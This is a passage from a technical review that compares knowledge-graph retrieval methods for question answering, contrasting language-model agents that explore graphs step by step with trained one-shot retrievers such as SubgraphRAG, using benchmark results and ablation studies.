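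The agents had the most trouble with questions that name three or more topic entities, even when the answer was one hop from each. They search from each entity more or less independently, so they often fail to notice that all the searches reach the same neighbor. One question asks which genre the painter Johan Georg Schwartze has in common with a painting by Alexander Andreyevich Ivanov in the Russian Museum. To find the answer, landscape art, a system must look up Schwartze's genres, identify the one painting that links Ivanov to the museum, and look up that painting's genre.

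- Think-on-Graph searched from Schwartze only. It reached its depth limit without enough evidence and discarded everything it had found.
- Plan-on-Graph searched from all three entities and found Schwartze's link to landscape art, but it couldn't pick out the painting that met both conditions.
- SubgraphRAG found the painting and three of the four gold triples. It missed the painting's genre, and the reader answered incorrectly.
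- Reasoning on Graphs predicted a chain from the museum through its collection to a genre, and another from the artist through his works to a genre. Together the chains brought in all four gold triples and about 65 others, and the reader answered correctly.

As in a comparison question, both conditions on the painting are given, so step-by-step search has no advantage in finding it.

Chains with a single starting point suit the agents better, but Plan-on-Graph often decided too early that it had enough evidence. One question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives. Plan-on-Graph retrieved one triple, which links the bird to Nauru, then stopped and answered incorrectly. Without the graph, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the country and the anthem but attributed the lyrics to a former president, so the agent stopped before retrieving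 the facts it needed.

Think-on-Graph retrieved 28 triples for this question, including all three gold triples, and led to the correct answer, Margaret Hendrie. SubgraphRAG also found the gold triples, ranking them fifth, eighth and ninth out of 200. Its single pass worked because the question mentions an anthem and a lyricist, so a program can recognize the second- and third-hop triples without first learning that the country is Nauru. Reasoning on Graphs retrieved nothing. Its training questions did not include "endemic to", the relation that connects the bird to Nauru, and it instead proposed "country of origin" and an invented relation called "native bird".

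A stronger reader widened the gap between SubgraphRAG and Think-on-Graph. With GPT-4o-mini, SubgraphRAG scored 61.6% and Think-on-Graph 45.7%, a gap of 16 points. With GPT-5-mini, the gap was 25 points. GPT-5-mini made better use of long lists in which barely 1% of the triples were relevant, and its accuracy kept rising as the lists grew to 500 triples. The newer model didn't help Think-on-Graph find more facts, since its triple recall was 35.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 32.8% with GPT-5-mini.

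The systems' ranking on GTSQA is almost the reverse of their ranking on CWQ, where Plan-on-Graph's published score is 75.0% and SubgraphRAG's is 63.5%. Cattaneo and colleagues attribute this to errors in CWQ and to its simpler questions. But they copied the CWQ scores from earlier papers and labeled them all as GPT-4o-mini results, although Plan-on-Graph's came from GPT-4. This difference in models probably explains some of the reversal.

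### How much of the lead comes from training

The comparison favors SubgraphRAG in several ways. It learned from 30,477 questions from the same generator as the test, while the agents had no training on the task. It also returned 200 triples against 4 to 8 for the agents, and a longer list is more likely to include the right facts. But length alone doesn't explain SubgraphRAG's recall, because SR returned 73 triples on average and found fewer of the gold triples than Plan-on-Graph did with four.

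The systems may not have searched the same graph either. SubgraphRAG chose from a small graph for each question. Each graph had at most 30,000 edges before the researchers added decoys, and they restored any gold triple that trimming had removed. Cattaneo and colleagues describe the agents as searching the whole extract of 2.5 million entities. If so, the agents could follow many more wrong paths.

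The methods did not use equal compute, but here the agents had more model calls. Cattaneo and colleagues let Think-on-Graph keep five paths and search four hops deep, which allows 2 × 5 × 4 + 4 + 1 = 45 calls per question under the method's formula, while SubgraphRAG needs only one.

Training on gold subgraphs also helped, but only a little. SubgraphRAG scored 78.2% when trained on them and 75.1% when trained on shortest paths, which developers usually use, so it would have beaten the agents either way. Shortest paths can be misleading. For the question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, the right path runs through his son and grandson to "saint", but the shortest path is a single edge from Gregory to "saint", because Gregory is also a saint.

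After training only on GTSQA, SubgraphRAG raised GPT-5-mini's score on Mintaka, a set of human-written questions for Wikidata, from 79.1% to 85.8%. This was nearly as high as the 86.1% it reached after training on Mintaka itself. Reasoning on Graphs barely improved on the reader alone. Generating training questions requires only a graph and a language model, and the researchers also generated questions for a biomedical graph. A company without labeled questions could therefore train a retriever this way.

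SubgraphRAG did less well on questions with unfamiliar shapes, and Reasoning on Graphs beat it on most of them. SubgraphRAG was weakest on questions that combine conditions on one entity and then require another hop, as the painting question does. Fewer than 1% of the training questions have this structure. An untrained agent has no such bias toward familiar shapes, but its overall score was much lower.

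To see how much the training matters, one would want a one-shot retriever without any. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve on Graph*, ran such a retriever. It ranks the triples near the topic entities against the question once and passes the best ones to the reader. They compared it with the same two agents, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, for every role. The scores are Hits@1:

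| System | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA | GTSQA | WikiWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, step-by-step prompting | 40.9 | 28.4 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 47.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 49.2 | 32.8 | 57.4 | 35.0 | 53.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 55.2 | 36.9 | 63.0 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| One-shot ranking, no training | 68.3 | 37.7 | 56.3 | 37.9 | 70.4 |

Think-on-Graph and the untrained one-shot retriever differ by about three questions out of 1,622 on GTSQA, and they are also close on CWQ. One-shot ranking does clearly better on WebQSP and WikiWebQuestions, and Think-on-Graph does better on GrailQA. So most of SubgraphRAG's 25-point lead in the other test probably comes from training, a longer list of triples and a reader that could use that list. Training also helps agents. Two agents that Sun, Zhao and colleagues trained with Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 48% on GTSQA.

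Both comparisons use agents designed in 2023 and 2024. Neither includes Search-on-Graph, which beat SubgraphRAG's published score on CWQ. GTSQA also has no questions that require counting, filtering or negation, and every system received the correct topic entities.

### A language model against a fixed rule

GTSQA compares whole systems that differ in many ways. *RLM-on-KG* (Volpini and Raad, 2026) changes only the part that decides where to look next, to find out when it is worth using a language model to steer the search. Volpini and Raad work at WordLift, which sells knowledge graph software.

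Their graph is simpler than Freebase or Wikidata. A program cut five novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, into passages of up to 240 words and marked the people, organizations and places in each one. Two entities are neighbors if they appear in the same passage. The edges have no relation names, so a model can see that two characters occur together but not that one is the other's sister. Volpini and Raad call this a mention graph. They asked 519 questions about the novels and had four retrievers return up to 20 passages each:

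- Similarity search returns the 20 passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's.
- One-hop expansion finds the eight closest passages, takes the entities they mention most, adds other passages about those entities, and keeps the 20 closest to the question.
- The fixed rule finds the entities named in the question and collects their passages. It then moves on to their neighbors, up to three hops away, and stops once it has 20 passages.
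- The language model chooses among nine tools for searching, expanding, reading and collecting. When it stops, a program ranks what it found by similarity to the question, with a small bonus for passages that the model marked as relevant.

Volpini and Raad scored the passages by F1 against those containing the evidence. They ran the test once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model and once with Claude Haiku 4.5:

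| Retriever | Tokens per question | F1, Gemini run | F1, Claude run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | about 2,000 | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Fixed rule | about 5,000 | 43.3% | 42.8% |
| One-hop expansion | about 2,000 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Language model | about 50,000 | 45.8% | 47.2% |

The language model beat the fixed rule by 2.5 points with Gemini and 4.4 with Claude, and both differences are statistically significant. But the rule was a weak baseline, scoring about two points below one-hop expansion. Gemini's gain over one-hop expansion was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Claude's was 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.3.

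The comparison with the rule isolates the value of good navigation less well than it seems to. The rule could use only four of the nine tools and couldn't read a passage in full. It also stopped at 20 passages, so it had little to choose from when ranking them. The model ran for about ten turns and visited 27 entities on average. A rule that collected 60 passages and kept the best 20 might have closed some of the gap, but Volpini and Raad didn't test one.

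They conclude that the model helps by finding candidates, which similarity scores should then rank. An early experiment with 20 questions is consistent with this: the F1 of one-hop expansion fell by 6.8 points when they added a more elaborate ranking formula.

Exploration improved results, but the model used about 25 times as many tokens as one-hop expansion, mostly to read what its tools returned, and took two to five minutes per question, compared with less than a second. Volpini and Raad estimate that exploration with Claude Haiku 4.5 costs 7.2 cents per question. They suggest using one-hop expansion by default and the model only for questions whose evidence looks scattered.

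### Scattered and concentrated evidence

That advice depends on how much scattered evidence matters. Volpini and Raad grouped the questions by how many passages contain evidence. Gemini's gain over the fixed rule didn't rise steadily with that number. It was 1.9 points on questions with up to five such passages, 3.2 on those with six to ten, and 2.4 on those with eleven or more. On questions with eleven or more, Gemini also gained 1.4 points over one-hop expansion and won 56% of the questions where the two methods differed.

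The differences look larger in some smaller groups of questions. On questions that require complex reasoning and have at least eleven passages of evidence, Gemini beat one-hop expansion 18 times, lost 8 times and tied 7 times. On complex questions with one to five passages, Volpini and Raad report a 33% win rate, but that is one win and two losses.

One question with 13 evidence passages shows the model at its best. The fixed rule visited 27 entities, quickly ran out of new material, and reached an F1 of 0.35. One-hop expansion reached 0.52. The model visited 32 entities over 12 turns, following indirect links such as a character's associates and the places mentioned with them. It found eight evidence passages that the rule had missed and reached 0.61.

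The same persistence lowered the model's score on another question, which had ten evidence passages. These passages lay close to the entities named in the question, and both the fixed rule and one-hop expansion scored 0.80. The model made 34 tool calls and visited 54 entities, moving on to minor characters and other chapters. This brought in irrelevant passages, and it scored 0.40.

A live system can't count the evidence passages in advance, so it would need some other sign that a question calls for a longer search. Volpini and Raad propose a few, such as the number of entities in the question, but haven't tested them.

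The results also depend on the size of the graph and the strength of the model. Each of 50 questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, had its own graph of about 20 passages. On these, Claude beat the fixed rule by 1.7 points but trailed one-hop expansion by 2.8. On 100 questions about the novels, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was not reliably better than the rule, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model run locally, failed to finish 53 of them.

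Volpini and Raad measured only retrieval, so it is unknown whether Claude's 2.4 extra points led to more correct answers. The list of evidence passages is also approximate. The benchmark gives evidence as sentences, but none of the 170 that were checked matched the text of a novel word for word. A program therefore assigned each sentence to the passages most similar to it, and some of the weaker matches were wrong. The program used the same similarity model that the retrievers use for ranking, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. The novels are also famous enough that the language models probably knew the plots, which could have helped them decide where to look.

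### Acting one step at a time or searching automatically

A program can also do part of the search while the model keeps reasoning. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) compares two such arrangements on 1,210 questions across seven of the graphs that Jin and colleagues built for Graph Chain-of-Thought.

In the agent version, the model writes a thought and then calls one of Jin and colleagues' four functions. In the automatic version, the model writes a thought, and a program extracts the entities from it and searches around each unvisited one. The model still prunes the relations and entities, as in Think-on-Graph. Both versions therefore explore the graph, but they differ in how much of the route the model plans.

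Amayuelas and colleagues combined each version with several reasoning strategies. In a chain of thought, the model follows one line of reasoning. In a tree of thought, it writes several possible next steps, and an evaluation prompt keeps the three most promising. They also ran a one-shot baseline that finds the nodes whose text best matches the question and adds their immediate neighbors. The table gives the average over the seven graphs of Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the wording of the correct answer appears in the response in the same order:

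| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Llama 3.1 (405B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, best nodes and their neighbors | 27.1 | 33.6 | 33.1 |
| Chain, automatic search | 32.6 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Chain, agent | 21.3 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| Tree, automatic search | 34.0 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| Tree, agent | 38.4 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

With a single chain, the smallest model did worse as an agent than with one-shot retrieval, and much worse than with automatic search. The 70B model did better as an agent. At 405B the two versions did equally well, so greater size did not reliably help. Amayuelas and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers, but their table gives identical scores for both versions at this size, evidently by mistake. The agent also needed more steps than automatic search before it pulled ahead.

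With a tree, the agent beat one-shot retrieval at every model size, and the gap grew to 27 points for the largest model. This is strong evidence for exploration on these graphs, since each comparison uses the same model and the same questions. But the one-shot baseline has no trained retriever, and it retrieves only one hop around the nodes it finds, so it can't answer many questions that take two hops. The tree also takes much longer to run. A third strategy, which merges separate lines of reasoning, did no better than the tree on the two graphs where the researchers tried it.

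Rules written for particular questions can beat an agent on those questions and fail on others. *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) compared the two on an industrial knowledge graph, using Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 11 queries the graph rules were designed for, the rules averaged an F1 of 0.57 and the agent 0.48. On queries the developers had not seen when they wrote the rules, the agent often scored higher. It scored 1.00 against the rules' 0.29 on a query about dates and 0.42 against 0 on one that required aggregation, but 0.74 against 0.87 on one about the impact of a failure. With only 23 queries in total, the averages mean little, but the pattern is plausible because a rule covers only the cases its author foresaw.

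### Equal budgets and newer models

None of these experiments gives an agent and a one-shot retriever the same budget, and it is hard to define a budget that would apply to both. The developer sets how many triples SubgraphRAG retrieves, but how much an agent reads depends on what it finds. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) compares retrievers under a fixed limit on subgraph size. It leaves out GraphWalker and TRACE, the two agents that lead on WebQSP and CWQ, because they query the graph interactively and are not limited to a single subgraph.

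Agents are easier to compare with each other than with one-shot retrievers, because they can be given the same number of steps. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* compares one agent taking 30 steps per question with three agents taking 10 each. On a biomedical graph, the three agents placed a correct result first for 47.3% of questions, against 44.3% for the single agent. The difference was 2.2 points on an academic graph and 0.6 on a shopping graph. A one-shot retriever could be given a matching allowance by letting the reader see as many tokens as the agent reads, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

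*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares an agent that walks a graph with a system that puts about 17,000 tokens into one prompt and answers with a single database query. It tests five models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The agent reads about a third as many tokens if each token is counted once. But it takes 11 to 15 turns and resends its growing conversation each time, and a provider may charge for the repeated tokens. When many questions arrive together, the long prompt can be stored and reused, which makes the single-query system cheaper. The agent is cheaper for a single question with nothing stored.

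In similar tests on plain text, *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) found that splitting questions into parts and searching repeatedly clearly improved retrieval over a single search on most question sets, though not on MuSiQue. These gains may not carry over to knowledge graphs, where a one-shot retriever can reach a bridge entity's facts without first identifying that entity.

The experiments that compare accuracy use GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older or smaller models as readers and explorers, all well below the frontier of late 2026. Stronger models could change the result in either direction. GPT-5-mini's better handling of long lists helped one-shot retrieval in GTSQA, while exploration tied with one-hop expansion when using Gemini but did slightly better than it when using Claude Haiku 4.5.

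## What depth, width, edge choice and stopping contribute

The comparisons on GTSQA and on the five novels score whole systems, so they give little evidence of how much each part of an agent contributes. Researchers measure this with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part, keep the rest the same and measure how much the score changes.

### Choosing edges without a language model

Sun and colleagues ran their ablations of Think-on-Graph on random samples of 1,000 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP, with ChatGPT as the model. In one of them, a small program took over the pruning. It ranked relations and entities by how well their text matched the question, while ChatGPT only judged whether the evidence was sufficient and wrote the answer. They tried two such programs:

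- BM25, a formula that search engines have long used, scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It can't match synonyms, so for a question about a team's "coach", a relation called "manager" gets no credit.
- SentenceBERT is a small text encoder, so it compares meanings and can connect "coach" with "manager".

| What picks the edges | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.8 | 76.2 |
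| SentenceBERT | 51.7 | 66.3 |
| BM25 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| No graph, step-by-step prompting | 37.6 | 62.0 |

Using ChatGPT to choose edges added about 7 points on CWQ and between 10 and 17.5 on WebQSP. When BM25 chose the edges instead, the agent scored lower on WebQSP than ChatGPT did without a graph. Think-on-Graph answers from memory when its search fails, so the low score probably means ChatGPT often accepted irrelevant paths as sufficient evidence.

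When a small program such as SentenceBERT does the pruning, widening the beam adds no language model calls. Sun and colleagues kept five paths instead of three, and the WebQSP score with SentenceBERT rose from 66.3% to 68.5%. This recovered about a fifth of the loss from replacing the language model as pruner.

Both programs compared every option with the whole question, which puts them at a disadvantage after the first hop. In the Canberra example, the useful relation is "prime minister", but the question asks about a majority party. The agent in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*, called ARK, also uses BM25 but avoids this problem, because its language model writes a new search phrase for each call. ARK has two tools:

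- Global search returns the nodes anywhere in the graph whose text best matches the phrase, five by default.
- Neighborhood exploration returns up to 20 neighbors of one node. The model can restrict them to certain kinds of node or edge and have BM25 rank them against the phrase.

In tests of ARK with GPT-4.1, replacing BM25, a simple word-matching method, with a modern text encoder lowered the share of questions with a correct result in first place from 55.8% to 47.1% on an online shopping graph and from 48.2% to 43.2% on a biomedical one. On an academic publishing graph, the share rose from 73.4% to 75.9%. Simple word matching therefore seems good enough for ranking edges if a language model decides at each step what to look for.

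The developers also removed parts of the tools and tested each version on a random tenth of the questions:

| Version of ARK | Shopping | Academic | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58.5 | 79.2 | 49.2 |
| Neighbors not ranked against a phrase | 56.0 | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| Neighbors not restricted by kind | 55.5 | 79.2 | 42.2 |
| Global search only | 54.5 | 30.5 | 23.1 |

The samples have only about 160 to 270 questions, so the differences on the shopping graph are a handful of answers. The losses in the bottom row for the other two graphs are far too large to be due to chance. Many questions on those graphs depend on relations, and an agent that can't follow edges gets less than half as many right, however often it searches. The shopping questions mostly describe a product, and 88% of ARK's calls on that graph were to global search.

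Restricting neighbors by kind helped only on the biomedical graph, where the average node has 125 edges and there are 18 kinds of relation. The academic graph has just four kinds of relation, so there is less to filter out. Edge names may also matter, since a language model beat a fixed rule only narrowly on Volpini and Raad's graph of novels, whose edges have no names.

### How deep and how wide to search

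Sun and colleagues varied the depth and width of Think-on-Graph from 1 to 4. The score rose with both, though more slowly beyond a depth of 3, and they set both to 3 to limit computation.

They also tested a version that used only the highest-scoring path as evidence, which scored 30.1% on CWQ and 46.1% on WebQSP, about 30 points below the full method and well below ChatGPT without a graph. Errors add up along a single path, and one wrong choice leaves the model with no useful evidence. This was the largest effect in any of their ablations, and it came from changing how much evidence the search keeps rather than how it picks each edge.

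Other changes mattered less. Writing the paths as sentences or chains instead of triples lowered the score by at most 1.6 points on CWQ and about 3 on WebQSP. Searching Wikidata instead of Freebase lowered it from 58.8% to 54.9% on CWQ and from 76.2% to 68.6% on WebQSP. Sun and colleagues point out that a larger graph is harder to search and prune, but also that both question sets come from Freebase, which gives Freebase an advantage.

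*Ctrl-G* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the resources used by each extra hop and path. Its agent hides entity names from a remote language model, which plans the search and ranks paths, while a smaller local model explores the graph and checks the evidence. A program searches outwards from all the topic entities at once for paths that connect them, instead of extending paths one edge at a time. Depth here is the number of edges the search may go from each topic entity, so with two topic entities, a depth of 1 allows a connecting path of two edges.

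With three paths kept, increasing the depth from 1 to 3 raised accuracy on CWQ from 56.2% to 64.2%. At a depth of 3, the agent made 6.8 calls to the remote model per question. Increasing the depth to 4 added 0.2 points and raised the number of calls to 8.4. Keeping five paths instead of three also added 0.2 points and raised the number of calls to 8.1. Giving the ranking step 120 candidate paths instead of 80 added 0.1 points.

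Both agents therefore level off at about three hops and three paths. The plateau in hops is probably due to the questions as much as the agents, because a fourth hop can't help if almost no question needs one. The best depth would be greater on a benchmark with longer chains, but neither test included such questions.

### Longer searches and repeated searches

An agent that calls tools has no fixed depth or width, but a developer can let it run for longer or have it try several times. *Inference Scaled GraphRAG* (Thompson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the agent from Graph Chain-of-Thought, which has four functions for reading a graph. The researchers allowed the agent 10, 25 or 50 steps. At each step, they had the model propose between 1 and 16 function calls and ran the most common one.

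The scores are a kind of F1 that measures how close the wording of the answer is to that of the correct answer, so they are not shares of correct answers. The second column is the largest number of times the model may have to write a step:

| Steps and votes | Most samples | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 1 vote | 10 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 36.6 |
| 50 steps, 1 vote | 50 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
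| 10 steps, 16 votes | 160 | 39.4 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| 50 steps, 16 votes | 800 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 64.0 |

Adding steps helped much more than adding votes. With 50 steps and no voting, all three models scored higher than with 10 steps and 16 votes, using less than a third of the maximum compute. The extra steps alone raised the strongest model's score by 22 points, the largest gain of the three.

Thompson and colleagues attribute this to how the functions are designed. Moving one hop usually takes two calls, one to list a node's neighbors and another to read what they are. Reaching a node three hops away therefore takes at least six calls, so a search limited to ten steps has few left to recover from a wrong turn. Voting can't make up for this, because it makes each step more reliable but doesn't extend the search.

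ARK's test with equal step limits points the other way. Three searches of up to 10 steps beat one of up to 30 by at most 3 points in first-place results, and by more in recall, the share of all correct nodes that appear in the top 20 results:

| Graph | Recall, one search of 30 steps | Recall, three searches of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 54.6 | 60.6 |
| Academic | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| Biomedical | 58.3 | 67.0 |

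ARK merges the three lists by ranking nodes by how many of the searches chose them. This voting accounts for much of the gain in correct top results. When the developers instead put one list after another, so that the top result was normally the first search's own choice, the share of biomedical questions with a correct top result fell from 48.2% to 44.7%.

Both setups in this test have a limit of 30 steps, but they may not use the same number, because an agent can stop early. If a single agent finishes after 12 steps, three agents that each use nearly all of their 10 steps will have used more than twice as many. Some of the three agents' advantage may therefore come from extra computing. The three searches can run at the same time, though, so the user doesn't have to wait three times as long.

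The two results are consistent if extra steps help only until the search is long enough to reach the answer. ARK's neighborhood tool returns the neighbors' text along with their names, so each call provides more information, and successful searches rarely needed more than ten such calls. Failed searches on the academic and biomedical graphs mostly either never followed an edge or kept expanding without finding anything relevant. Allowing longer searches doesn't help with either problem, but starting a new search may.

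### A second model to read the lists

Most of what a tool-calling agent reads does not help it answer the question. The agent in *Delegate or Pay* therefore leaves the reading to a cheaper decision model, which returns only a probability for each of a fixed set of options. The main model, called the navigator, just plans the search.

One WebQSP question asks who the head coach of Inter Milan is. The agent answers it in four steps:

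1. The navigator asks to follow a relation from Inter Milan that fits the goal "head coach". The decision model reads the club's 199 relations and picks the one for managers. The navigator learns only that this relation leads to 73 records, each with fields for the manager, the team, and the start and end of the term. It also gets the names of the two next-best relations in case the choice was wrong.
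2. The navigator asks for the records whose term has no end date or the latest one. The decision model judges all 73 records and keeps 3.
3. The navigator asks for the record with the latest start date. The decision model selects Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013.
4. The navigator gives its answer, and a program checks that it occurs in the facts cited as evidence.

The navigator reads neither the 199 relations nor the 73 records. The table compares this agent with Search-on-Graph, in which a single model reads everything. Both use GLM-5.3-Flash as the main model, and the token counts are thousands per question:

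| Benchmark | Correct, new agent | Correct, Search-on-Graph | Read by navigator | Read by decision model | Read by Search-on-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 89.7 | 90.4 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| CWQ | 81.6 | 79.4 | 10.6 | 25.1 | 64.3 |
| GrailQA | 87.4 | 86.2 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 25.3 |
| SimpleQuestions | 73.9 | 73.9 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 20.5 |

The two agents are about equally accurate, but the main model in the new agent reads 4 to 6 times fewer tokens. With the decision model's tokens included, the total is still between a quarter and almost a half lower. The saving is greatest where entities have many neighbors. From the questions with the smallest search results to those with the largest, the text that Search-on-Graph reads grows by a factor of 9 to 14, while the navigator's grows by a factor of at most 2.1.

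*Delegate or Pay* then varies the size of each model on WebQSP. In the middle column, GLM-5.3-Flash is the navigator. In the last, the navigator changes and the decision model always has 4 billion parameters:

| Parameters | Correct, as decision model | Correct, as navigator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 77.8 | – |
| 2 billion | 84.3 | 70.0 |
| 4 billion | 88.7 | – |
| 9 billion | 89.4 | 84.6 |
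| 27 billion | 89.7 | 87.1 |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3-Flash) | – | 88.7 |
| 753 billion | – | 87.6 |

Reading the lists requires a model of about 4 billion parameters and planning the search requires one of about 27 billion, with little gain from larger models in either role. The navigator also makes more calls when the decision model is weaker: 5.4 per question with the smallest one, compared with 3.0 with the largest. However, WebQSP questions rarely take more than two hops, so planning may require a larger model on harder questions.

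These results help to explain why Think-on-Graph's score on WebQSP fell 10 points when Sun and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with SentenceBERT as the pruner. Choosing edges takes some understanding of language, but far less than a frontier model has. The 4-billion-parameter decision model scores within a point of one almost seven times its size. Unlike SentenceBERT, it also has the advantage of receiving the navigator's current goal along with the question.

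The new agent has trouble with long lists. It answered 85% of CWQ questions correctly when none of the lists it built had more than five rows, but only 42% when at least one list had more than 500, which is 17.1 points below Search-on-Graph on the same questions. The decision model judges up to 64 rows per request, so filtering 2,000 rows takes 32 requests, more than the agent may use for one question. A tool for finding the entities two lists share would make many of these long filters unnecessary, but the navigator doesn't have one.

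### Deciding when to stop and whether to explore

Think-on-Graph lets the model decide when to stop, so the length of its search varies greatly between runs. On CWQ, Sun and colleagues counted 14.3 calls per question with ChatGPT. *Delegate or Pay* reports 8.7 with GLM-5.3-Flash, and Tan and colleagues report 21.7. Park, Yang and colleagues counted 27.7 with GPT-4o-mini in *ProgRAG*. That is more than the maximum of 22 under the default settings, so they must have searched more widely or counted differently.

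A model can stop too soon, as Plan-on-Graph did on the question about Nauru's anthem, or keep searching when it already has the answer. ProgRAG (AAAI 2026) plans the number of hops instead of having the model judge when to stop. For each topic entity, a language model breaks the question into a chain of simpler questions, and the number of questions sets the number of hops. For each simpler question, trained ranking programs shortlist relations and then triples for the language model to choose from. If ProgRAG finds no plausible answer, it goes back and tries relations it had passed over.

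Park and colleagues removed ProgRAG's parts one at a time, using Gemma 2 (9B) as the model. These are the three largest losses on CWQ:

| Version of ProgRAG | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.5 | 73.7 |
| Model doesn't narrow down the relations | 84.2 | 65.4 |
| Reader doesn't get partial paths | 88.5 | 63.9 |
| Question not split into simpler ones | 88.0 | 51.1 |

Park and colleagues take the 22.6-point loss in the bottom row as a sign that planning the depth works better than letting the model decide when to stop. But splitting the question both sets the depth and gives the ranking programs a short, specific question to match at each hop. The loss may come from removing those short questions, and this test can't separate the two effects. Keeping the short questions while letting the model decide when to stop would have been more informative.

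A depth fixed in advance can also be too small. A plan for the Canberra question might have two steps, finding the country and then its majority party. The graph has no "majority party" relation, so the search would need an extra hop through the prime minister. Going back to untried relations might still find the answer, but only if one of them leads directly to the party.

Partial paths matter when the answer lies in the middle of a path. To find which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date, a search goes from Rutherford to his schools and then to their founding dates, but the answer is a school. ProgRAG gives the answering model every partial path as well as the complete ones. Without the partial paths, its score on CWQ questions that ask for an extreme fell from 70.6% to 29.4%. On questions with a simple chain, leaving them out made little difference (72.2% against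 70.8%).

Ctrl-G's results also suggest that planning helps. When Tan and colleagues removed the step that analyzes the question and sketches the expected path, accuracy on CWQ fell from 66.2% to 54.2%, and the agent made more remote calls. They also compared two versions of the agent that ran entirely on Qwen3-32B and each averaged 10.8 calls and 14,500 input tokens per question. The version that separated planning from exploring and checking scored 68.0%, while the version that did not scored 48.5%. Giving the second version more calls had raised its score by only 3.3 points.

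The decision to stop can also come before any exploration. In *RJE* (2025), short for Retrieval-Judgment-Exploration, a program first retrieves the chains of relations that best fit the question and ranks the resulting paths. A language model then judges whether the best paths are enough to answer the question. If they are not, it splits the question into parts and explores the graph until it has enough evidence. This makes one-shot retrieval the default and keeps exploration for harder questions, much as Volpini and Raad suggest for their graph of novels. But the model itself makes this judgment, so such a system can stop too soon for the same reason as Think-on-Graph.

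Ctrl-G stopped after the first of its three phases on 61% to 76% of questions across three benchmarks. In that phase, it searches for paths that connect the topic entities. If these aren't enough, it writes a follow-up question, and after that it guesses a possible answer and checks it against the graph. On CWQ, before it began to reuse experience from earlier questions, the agent used 3.9 calls per question with the first phase alone and 7.3 with all three.

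### What ablations leave open about one-shot retrieval

Performance fell most when the evidence was reduced to a single path, the agent could not follow edges, or the plan was removed. Replacing the model that picks the edges with a text-matching program caused a smaller but still large drop. On CWQ, searching beyond about three hops and three paths barely improved performance. These effects come from different agents and models, so only their rough order is meaningful.

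These ablations don't show that exploration beats one-shot retrieval, because they compare an agent with weakened versions of itself. Think-on-Graph with SentenceBERT as the pruner is a poor stand-in for a one-shot retriever because it keeps only three paths, a number its developers chose for a version with a better pruner. It scored 66.3% on a sample of WebQSP questions with ChatGPT. SubgraphRAG, which gave the same model 100 triples, scored 83.1% on WebQSP. SubgraphRAG's training on the benchmark explains part of the gap, but the larger number of triples probably matters too.

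The same is true of ProgRAG without its plan, which scored 51.1% on CWQ, compared with 56.3% for SubgraphRAG with ChatGPT. The two systems used different models, though ChatGPT is weaker than many current ones. Park and colleagues' analysis of errors on CWQ suggests that one-shot retrieval falls short when the model reads the retrieved facts. SubgraphRAG's facts contained the answer more often than those of Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, but the reader often failed to pick it out from 100 triples. An ablation that changes how an agent chooses edges doesn't measure this reading error.

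Another experiment with Ctrl-G comes closest to a direct test. Tan and colleagues changed only the retriever and kept the questions, models, prompts and stopping rule the same. On CWQ, the agent scored 62.0% with a retriever that ranks facts by similarity, 65.5% with one that retrieves them step by step, and 72.0% with Ctrl-G's own search for paths that connect the topic entities.

A program does most of the connecting search, following edges from all the topic entities without a language model choosing each one. Its lead is consistent with the results on GTSQA, where agents that search from each topic entity separately often missed the entity that links them. But the agent in this experiment could use the similarity retriever more than once, requesting more facts after reading the first ones.

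## Models trained to explore

Small neural networks learned to walk knowledge graphs by trial and error before language models could do it. DeepPath, which Xiong, Hoang and Wang published in 2017, and MINERVA, which followed in 2018, both used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and eventually receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. MINERVA's state consists of the question, the entity it has reached and the path so far. Each action follows one of that entity's edges, and the reward is 1 if the walk ends at a correct answer and 0 if not. DeepPath looks for chains of relations that connect two known entities, and its reward is higher for short and varied chains. Neither system can handle a question in ordinary language. MINERVA's questions are triples with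 a gap, such as (Canberra, country, ?). RANGER, a system from October 2026, again uses a small network instead of the language model to walk the graph.

When a language model explores the graph, the state is the conversation so far, and an action is a piece of text, usually a tool call. The model has already learned roughly what a relation such as "prime minister" means, so it doesn't have to learn every relation from rewards. On GTSQA, the best trained one-shot retrievers clearly beat two training-free agents, so a fair comparison needs trained agents.

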